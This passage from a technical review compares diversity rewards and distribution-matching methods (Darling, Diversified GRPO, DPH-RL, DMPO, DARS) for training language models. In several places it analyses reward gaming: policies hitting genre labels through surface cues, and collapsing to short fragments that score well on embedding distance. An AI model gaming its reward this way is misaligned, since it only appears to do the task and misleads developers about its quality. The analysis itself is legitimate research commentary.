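| Quality checks (average of four) | 96.7% | 93.2% |
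| Genre | 80.6% | 82.7% |
| Tone | 84.6% | 81.7% |
| Style | 89.3% | 91.7% |

People agree with each other on about 85% of the labels that determine the category scores, and the judge agrees with people at about the same rate. The judge is therefore about as reliable as a person, but people often disagree about genre. These figures include agreement by chance, which is high if most stories have the same tone. The check didn't cover the judge's lists of named entities.

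A policy might still learn to earn the reward with surface cues, such as a spaceship in the first paragraph, a joke in the last line, or narration recast as dialogue. If nine stories in a group are fantasy and one is science fiction, each fantasy story has a genre score of 1/8 and the science fiction story scores 1. Genre makes up a quarter of the diversity score, so a cue that changes the label adds about 0.22 to that score.

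Solati Dehkordi and Lampos don't report this kind of gaming, and the higher human ratings suggest that much of the variety is real. But the same judge labelled the stories in both training and evaluation. Labelling the evaluation stories with a second judge could show whether the policy exploited the first, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment with mathematics.

### The same plot in another genre

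Even perfect labels would not reveal repeated plots. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos introduce their work with stories that differ in surface details but follow the same course of events, yet none of their four scores measures plot. Suppose a policy always writes about a lonely lighthouse keeper who finds a hidden letter. It can set the story in space, add a ghost, make the keeper funny and change his name, and the group will earn almost the full reward. The entity score doesn't detect the repetition either, because "lighthouse" and "keeper" are ordinary nouns.

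Names are especially easy to vary without changing anything else. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had models write stories with placeholders for the characters and choose the names afterwards, with a penalty for names already used often. The chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%, but choosing names this way did not vary the plots, which were already written.

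Language models can vary characters even when their plots are similar. *CriticaLLM* (2026), which uses language models to run role-playing games, asked several models for 200 plots each, all with the same theme and main characters. With proper nouns removed, every model's plots had an average cosine similarity above 0.7, while the antagonists varied more. The fixed theme accounts for some of the similarity.

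*Echoes in AI* (2025) measures plots more directly, by checking whether a story's plot elements recur when a model writes other continuations. Elements from Llama 3's stories often recurred, both in its own continuations and in GPT-4's, but elements from human stories rarely did. Applying this test to DivLM would show whether its stories differ in plot or only in their labels.

### Diversified GRPO and very short answers

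*Creative Priming*, published in November 2026 by Alon Albalak and colleagues, shows what can happen with embedding distance and a looser quality requirement. To test their own method, they built a baseline called Diversified GRPO, which carries the idea behind DDPO, the method of Chung and colleagues, over to online training. The reward, like Darling's, is a product:

reward = quality × average cosine distance to the other answers in the group

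Quality is the reward model's score after the sigmoid conversion described earlier, with a threshold of −5. An answer that scores 0 already has a quality of 0.993, so a policy gains almost nothing by improving it further. A second version also multiplies by the answer's average distance from eight answers generated by the untrained model.

Albalak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 21,075 open-ended prompts and drew 64 answers to each of 100 NoveltyBench prompts, which include requests for stories and jokes. A language model judge scored quality from 0 to 100. The last column gives the number of different meanings among the creative answers. An answer counts as creative if its quality is at least the untrained model's average for that prompt and its cosine distance from every reference answer is at least 0.2.

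| Model | Quality | Embedding distance | Distinct answers | Distinct creative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.5 | 0.123 | 18.1 | – |
| Diversified GRPO | 87.5 | 0.260 | 37.1 | 6.0 |
| Diversified GRPO, with distance from the untrained model | 77.3 | 0.340 | 33.4 | 7.6 |

The first version doubled the number of distinct answers and slightly lowered quality. Adding the distance from the untrained model raised the embedding distance further but lowered quality by ten points. It also reduced the number of distinct answers, so variety of meaning was falling even as embedding distance rose.

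The answers also became very short. The second version averaged 23 tokens, compared with 261 for the untrained model, and its sentences averaged five words. A bare name is a good answer to "Name one UFC fighter", but when asked for the coolest unsolved problem, the policy once replied "primes + even numbers = infinity." The judge scored this 11 out of 100, although its distance from the untrained model's answers was 0.46. Short fragments may earn more reward because they lack the phrases that longer answers share, and because the untrained model's answers are long. The brevity looks at least partly like gaming the reward, though Albalak and colleagues describe it as a change of style.

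The policy also kept some of its old patterns. The heroine of its highest-scoring printed story about a girl and her dog is named Elara, a name that Hamilton and Mimno found in 13% of their 20,000 stories. A reward based on embedding distance does little to discourage repeating a single word, such as a name.

### Whether rewarding creative answers defeats itself

Albalak and colleagues attribute these limits to the *creative paradox*. Training on a successful answer makes it more likely to recur, at which point it is no longer new. They predicted that sampling more answers per prompt during training wouldn't keep improving creativity, and they tested this prediction with the second version of the reward.

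| Answers per prompt in training | Quality | Distance from nearest reference answer | Distinct creative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77.3 | 0.256 | 7.6 |
| 16 | 74.7 | 0.269 | 7.9 |
| 32 | 81.5 | 0.280 | 15.3 |
| 64 | 69.1 | 0.335 | 9.7 |

The number of distinct creative answers doubled at 32 answers and then fell, which fits the prediction, but ordinary exploitation of the reward would produce the same pattern. At 64 answers, the policy's output was farthest from the reference answers and lowest in quality, as one would expect if the policy had become better at using poor text to increase that distance. Even at its peak, the number of distinct answers stayed below the 22.8 achieved by the paper's own hint-writing method.

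The paradox also can't be the whole explanation, because a product reward, like Darling's, decreases for an answer as it becomes common within a group.

They also tried to restore quality by raising the quality term to a power of up to 2. Quality stayed between 76.5 and 80.1, and they conclude that changing the balance doesn't help, but the sigmoid may be a simpler explanation. If most answers score well above −5, their quality term is close to 1, and squaring it changes almost nothing (0.993² = 0.986). A higher threshold or a minimum length would have been a stronger test, and either might also have prevented the one-line answers.

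## Aiming for a chosen distribution instead of the most diversity

Most diversity rewards go up whenever a policy's answers become less alike. One objection is that they keep rewarding more variation even when the answers already vary as much as they should.

Suppose 70% of people answer yes to a survey question and 30% answer no, and a developer wants a model to imitate them. Darling multiplies quality by diversity, and both answers are equally good, so if the policy answers yes with probability p, a yes gets an average reward of 1 − p and a no gets p. At 70/30, a no gets more than twice the reward of a yes, so training moves the policy to 50/50.

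Darling's reward stops favoring more diversity at a point determined by the quality scores rather than by how people actually answer. A diversity bonus that developers simply add may keep favoring more diversity even after the answers become useless, as in MoDA's ungated runs. Developers can instead choose the distribution that the policy should have and train the policy to match it.

### Models that vary more than people

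*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares models with people by *collision probability*, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. In the survey example, this is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 for people and 0.50 for a model that splits evenly, so the ratio of the model's figure to the people's is 0.86. A ratio above 1 means mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means *over-dispersion*, where the model varies more than its target.

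The researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on three opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a multiple-choice question. They compared each model's probabilities with the answers of at least 60 people from that group. Three models had collapsed, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5 2B, had close to the right amount of diversity, with median ratios between 0.99 and 1.10.

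They then fine-tuned the models on individual people's answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model's median ratio stayed within 10% of 1 on every survey. Training on less data could make the ratio worse, and Qwen3.5 2B's rose to 2.22 on one survey before it came back down. A model that reversed the 70/30 split would also have a ratio of 1, so the ratio alone doesn't prove that a model gives the right answers. But the models' distributions also moved closer to people's, and the median share of probability that a model would have to shift to match them fell from 32–76% to 6–11%.

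Clear over-dispersion appeared in programming. The models wrote 32 Python programs for each of up to 2,647 contest problems, and the researchers compared the programs' structure with that of accepted human solutions. Because programs are rarely exact copies of each other, the researchers measured average structural similarity instead of collision probability. The table compares each model on the same problems before and after fine-tuning on human solutions.

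| Model | Valid Python before fine-tuning | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 94.8% | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 43.1% | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 13.5% | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The two over-dispersed models are also the two that mostly failed to write valid Python. The comparison excludes invalid programs, but every human program solves the problem and the remaining model programs weren't checked for this, so some of the extra variety may be mistakes. The models' default settings also differed, since Qwen3.5 4B wrote out its reasoning first and Qwen3.5 2B didn't.

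These models had no diversity reward in the experiment, so the result shows that over-dispersion exists, but not that such rewards cause it. Generated stories still seem far from being too varied, since the average embedding distance between DivLM's stories was only about three quarters of that between human ones.

Fine-tuning on too little data can leave the ratio above or below 1, partly because of where a model starts. The researchers trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities. Before training, the ratio averaged about 0.24 for randomly initialised models and about 5.2 for models prepared to favour 32 common tokens. More data moved the ratio towards 1 in both languages.

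### Forward and reverse KL

To match a target, developers need a measure of the mismatch. The usual KL penalty is *reverse KL*, which averages over the policy's own answers. *Forward KL* swaps the two distributions and averages over the target's answers. If p is the policy and q the target,

forward KL = Σ q(y) · log(q(y)/p(y))

Suppose the target gives each of two answers half the time.

| Policy's split | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
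|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 99.99% / 0.01% | 0.69 | 3.91 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.69 | infinite |

Reverse KL levels off because it averages over the policy's samples, which rarely include the neglected answer. Forward KL keeps growing because it averages over the target's samples, and half of those are still that answer. People therefore call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mode-covering".

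Forward and reverse KL are both zero only when the policy matches the target, so the choice between them matters mainly when something else, such as a reward, moves the policy away from it. In the earlier example, two answers have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and are equally likely under the starting model, which serves here as the target q. Reverse KL gives the same split as before. With forward KL, the weaker answer's share s at the optimum satisfies 1/s − 1/(1 − s) = 0.2/β.

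| β | Weaker answer's share, reverse KL | Weaker answer's share, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 0.001 | practically 0 | 0.5% |

When β is small, halving it roughly halves the weaker answer's share under forward KL, but squares the odds against it under reverse KL. Forward KL therefore leaves the weaker answer some probability, but doesn't keep the two answers balanced. A split of 99.5% to 0.5% is still a collapse for most purposes, which is consistent with GX-Chen and colleagues' conclusion that either divergence can lead to a concentrated policy.

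Supervised fine-tuning also minimises forward KL, with the training data as the target. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* proves that the model's collision probability can't differ from people's by more than the square root of the forward KL, which limits how far the model can err towards either too little variety or too much. If people's collision probability is 0.58 and the forward KL is 0.01, the model's must lie between 0.48 and 0.68.

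The guarantee is weak for long texts because the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 200-token answer has a total divergence of 2, and the resulting limit of 1.41 is too loose to rule anything out. The guarantee also concerns only the chosen target. Fine-tuning on narrow data, as in the Olmo 3 Think line, pulls a model towards similarly narrow output.

### Five styles of SQL

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, compared the two penalties on a model they had set up to answer database questions in five styles of the query language SQL. They could recognise each style from the opening of the answer. After reinforcement learning, they drew 32 answers per question and counted the styles. The starting model used all five. After GRPO with reverse KL, mostly one remained, while forward KL preserved considerably more.

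They blame the mode-seeking nature of reverse KL, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the optimum under reverse KL keeps the original proportions of equally rewarded answers. Some styles may have received higher rewards, or the frequent ones may have been reinforced more often. The count also covers only how answers begin, so it doesn't show whether the queries themselves differed.

The full method, DPH-RL, uses forward KL only on problems that the model already solves nearly every time. To find them, the model attempts each problem eight times before training. On these problems, it then trains on its own correct answers, which is a practical way to minimise forward KL. On the others, it learns from the reward with no KL penalty.

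The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained on BIRD, a collection of database questions, and also tested on Spider, another collection. The method in the last row uses Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL, and rehearses on every training problem.

| Training | BIRD, one attempt | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, one attempt | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
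| GRPO, no KL penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| GRPO, reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| DPH-RL, rehearsal everywhere | 57.4% | 76.6% | 71.8% | 90.3% |

Forward and reverse KL did equally well on BIRD, but forward KL did better on Spider and in mathematics, which the training didn't cover. Before SQL training, the model's average pass@k on several sets of mathematics problems was 60.4%. After training, it was 48.5% with reverse KL and 61.0% with DPH-RL's forward KL. These results are stronger evidence that rehearsal preserves old abilities than that it adds variety on the trained task.

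Rehearsing on every problem raised pass@16 on BIRD above the starting model's, but single-attempt accuracy was lower than with ordinary GRPO. A model that stays close to its starting point on every problem also learns less from the reward.

### Matching rewards within a group

Minimising forward KL requires samples from the target. Developers have them if the target is a dataset or the starting model, but they can't easily sample answers in proportion to exp(reward/α). Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, approximate this target within each GRPO group. Their method, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), computes two shares for each answer i:

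target share = exp(rᵢ/α) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/α)

policy share = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Here rᵢ is the reward and ℓᵢ is the answer's average log-probability per token. DMPO adds the mean squared difference between the shares, weighted by λ, to the GRPO loss. The researchers chose squared error over forward KL itself because forward KL can cause very large updates when the policy gives an answer very little probability.

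With α = 1, three answers with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0 have target shares of 44%, 40% and 16%. The method depends on the GRPO term to make the zero-reward answer less likely, because its target share is still 16%.

The paper states that a perfect match makes the policy sample answers in proportion to exp(reward/α), but this doesn't follow when the match is per token. Suppose two answers score 1.0 and 0.9, and each is 100 tokens long. To match the target, their average log-probabilities per token must differ by 0.1, so their total log-probabilities differ by 10. The policy then samples the better answer about 22,000 times as often as the other, the same ratio as with a reverse KL penalty of 0.01.

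The main tests were puzzles such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, where many solutions are valid but few are close to the best. The table shows the results on puzzles given as images. The quality ratio compares each solution with one from a conventional solver and counts invalid solutions as 0.

| Training | Valid solutions | Quality ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.7% | 38.4% |
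| FlowRL, which matches a reward-based target with reverse KL | 58.6% | 38.9% |
| Pass@k reward, Meta's version | 56.0% | 33.3% |
| Pass@k reward, Seed's version | 62.7% | 34.8% |
| DMPO | 61.9% | 43.1% |

DMPO found the best solutions, although slightly more of the solutions from Seed's version were valid. On text puzzles, DMPO's quality ratio was 43.9% and GRPO's was 40.1%. On six sets of mathematics problems, average accuracy was 44.5% with DMPO and 42.5% with GRPO.

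These figures measure the quality of the solutions, not how many different ones the policy could produce. The DMPO policy's outputs had lower entropy than the GRPO policy's, which Li and colleagues interpret as "structured diversity". Counting the distinct solutions per puzzle would test diversity more directly. The matching term did little without the ordinary reward, with a quality ratio of 38.5%, so DMPO's gain depends on combining the two.

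### Dividing the reward by local density

A simpler target gives each answer a probability proportional to its reward. Sinha and colleagues aimed for this on their toy grid by dividing each reward by the answer's frequency. In a continuous space, exact repeats almost never occur, so Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, count nearby outcomes instead. Their method, DARS, represents each outcome by a vector v and computes

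densityᵢ = Σⱼ exp(−|vᵢ − vⱼ|² / (2h²))

scaled rewardᵢ = rᵢ / densityᵢ

where the sum runs over the whole group and h sets how close two outcomes must be to count as neighbours. If h is tiny, every density is about 1 and the rewards don't change. If h is huge, every density equals the group size, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the effect.

The ideal version has a clear stopping point. If developers could divide by the exact probability p(y), training would push each answer up or down by

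r(y) − R · p(y)

where R is the sum of all the rewards. With rewards of 1.0 and 0.5, R is 1.5 and the push disappears when the better answer has a probability of two thirds. Above that point, training lowers it.

Darling's product reward happens to settle at the same two thirds, because 1.0 · (1 − p) equals 0.5 · p when p is two thirds. But with three answers scoring 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4, proportional sampling gives them about 42%, 42% and 17%, while Darling's reward leads to 50%, 50% and 0%. The formula for DARS also closely resembles that of DRA-GRPO, which divides quality by 1 plus an answer's similarities to the others. Aiming for a chosen distribution and rewarding diversity are therefore less distinct than the objection to diversity rewards suggests.

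Shekhawat and colleagues first tested DARS on a square with four equally high reward peaks, where an agent starts in one corner, moves around and chooses where to stop. They compared it with GRPO and with a GFlowNet, a type of model designed to sample outcomes in proportion to their reward, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Method | Share of outcomes at each peak | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
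| GRPO | 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% | 6.96 |
| GFlowNet | 32%, 19%, 29%, 21% | 3.44 |
| DARS | 25%, 25%, 26%, 24% | 4.59 |

DARS balanced the peaks almost perfectly. But a policy that matched the target exactly would average a reward of about 3.5, so the DARS policy must have stayed too close to the centre of each peak. The GFlowNet matched the shape around each peak better.

In a second test, small language models rewrote prompts for a fixed image generator. The next table shows results for Qwen3 0.6B on prompts from the MS-COCO image collection. "Effective images" is the Vendi score, an entropy-based count of the distinct images in a set. "Alignment" is the similarity between an image and the original prompt, measured with CLIP, a model that compares images with text.

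| Reward | Method | Effective images | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and visual appeal | GRPO | 8.8 | 0.24 |
| Alignment and visual appeal | DARS | 13.0 | 0.24 |
| 1 if alignment exceeds 0.2, otherwise 0 | GRPO | 9.5 | 0.26 |
| 1 if alignment exceeds 0.2, otherwise 0 | DARS | 20.1 | 0.22 |

With the graded reward, DARS increased variety without a measured drop in alignment. However, CADS, an existing method that changes only how the image generator samples and doesn't rewrite prompts, reached 12.9 effective images with a higher alignment of 0.26.

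With the pass-or-fail reward, DARS doubled the variety, but alignment fell almost to the threshold of 0.2. One likely reason is that every image above the threshold earned the same reward, so the target distribution included many barely relevant images. The policy seems to have moved towards the distribution the researchers specified, and they don't describe the result as gaming.

### Where the target comes from

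With matching, developers must decide which distribution to aim for instead of how much diversity to reward. Survey responses are a natural target, but few other tasks come with 60 human responses to each prompt. Developers can instead choose the target themselves, as DivLM does with its even spread over genres, but then the target's proportions reflect their judgement.

Human proportions may also be the wrong goal for some tasks. If half of all people would suggest baking on a rainy afternoon, a model that simulates the public should suggest it half the time. But a user who asks for ten ideas wants baking to appear only once, so a diversity reward with a quality gate suits that request better than matching human proportions.

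A target distribution based on a reward model inherits the model's errors, and many small errors can add up when answers are sampled in proportion to reward. Suppose a prompt has 10 good answers that score 1.0 and 1,000 poor ones that score 0.1. The good answers have a total reward of 10 and the poor ones a total of 100, so a policy that samples exactly in proportion to reward gives a poor answer 91% of the time. Using exp(reward/α) with α = 0.1 reduces this to about 1%, but a small α also magnifies meaningless differences in score between good answers. Ordinary reward maximisation would avoid the poor answers but collapse onto a few good ones.

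Training that targets the starting model's distribution can preserve variety but can't add what that model lacked. DPH-RL rehearses only answers that the starting model produced, and Li and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation. For open-ended requests, the starting model has often collapsed already. Similarly, DMPO compares only the answers in the current group, so it can't restore a solution that the policy never samples. Diversity rewards also depend on sampling, but they can favour a rare new answer as soon as it appears.

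### Comparisons on the same task

None of these four studies tests distribution matching against an explicit diversity reward such as Darling or DQO. The closest comparison is DMPO against the two pass@k rewards, which encourage a group to contain at least one success but don't directly reward different answers. DMPO's quality ratio was at least eight points higher than either one's, but that comparison doesn't measure variety.

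Survey questions would allow a direct test of whether Darling's diversity reward produces too much variety, because the right amount is known. Researchers could train one copy of a model with that reward and another to match people's answers, then compare both with the answers of people who weren't in the training data. The results would reveal little about jokes or stories, for which nobody knows the right proportions.
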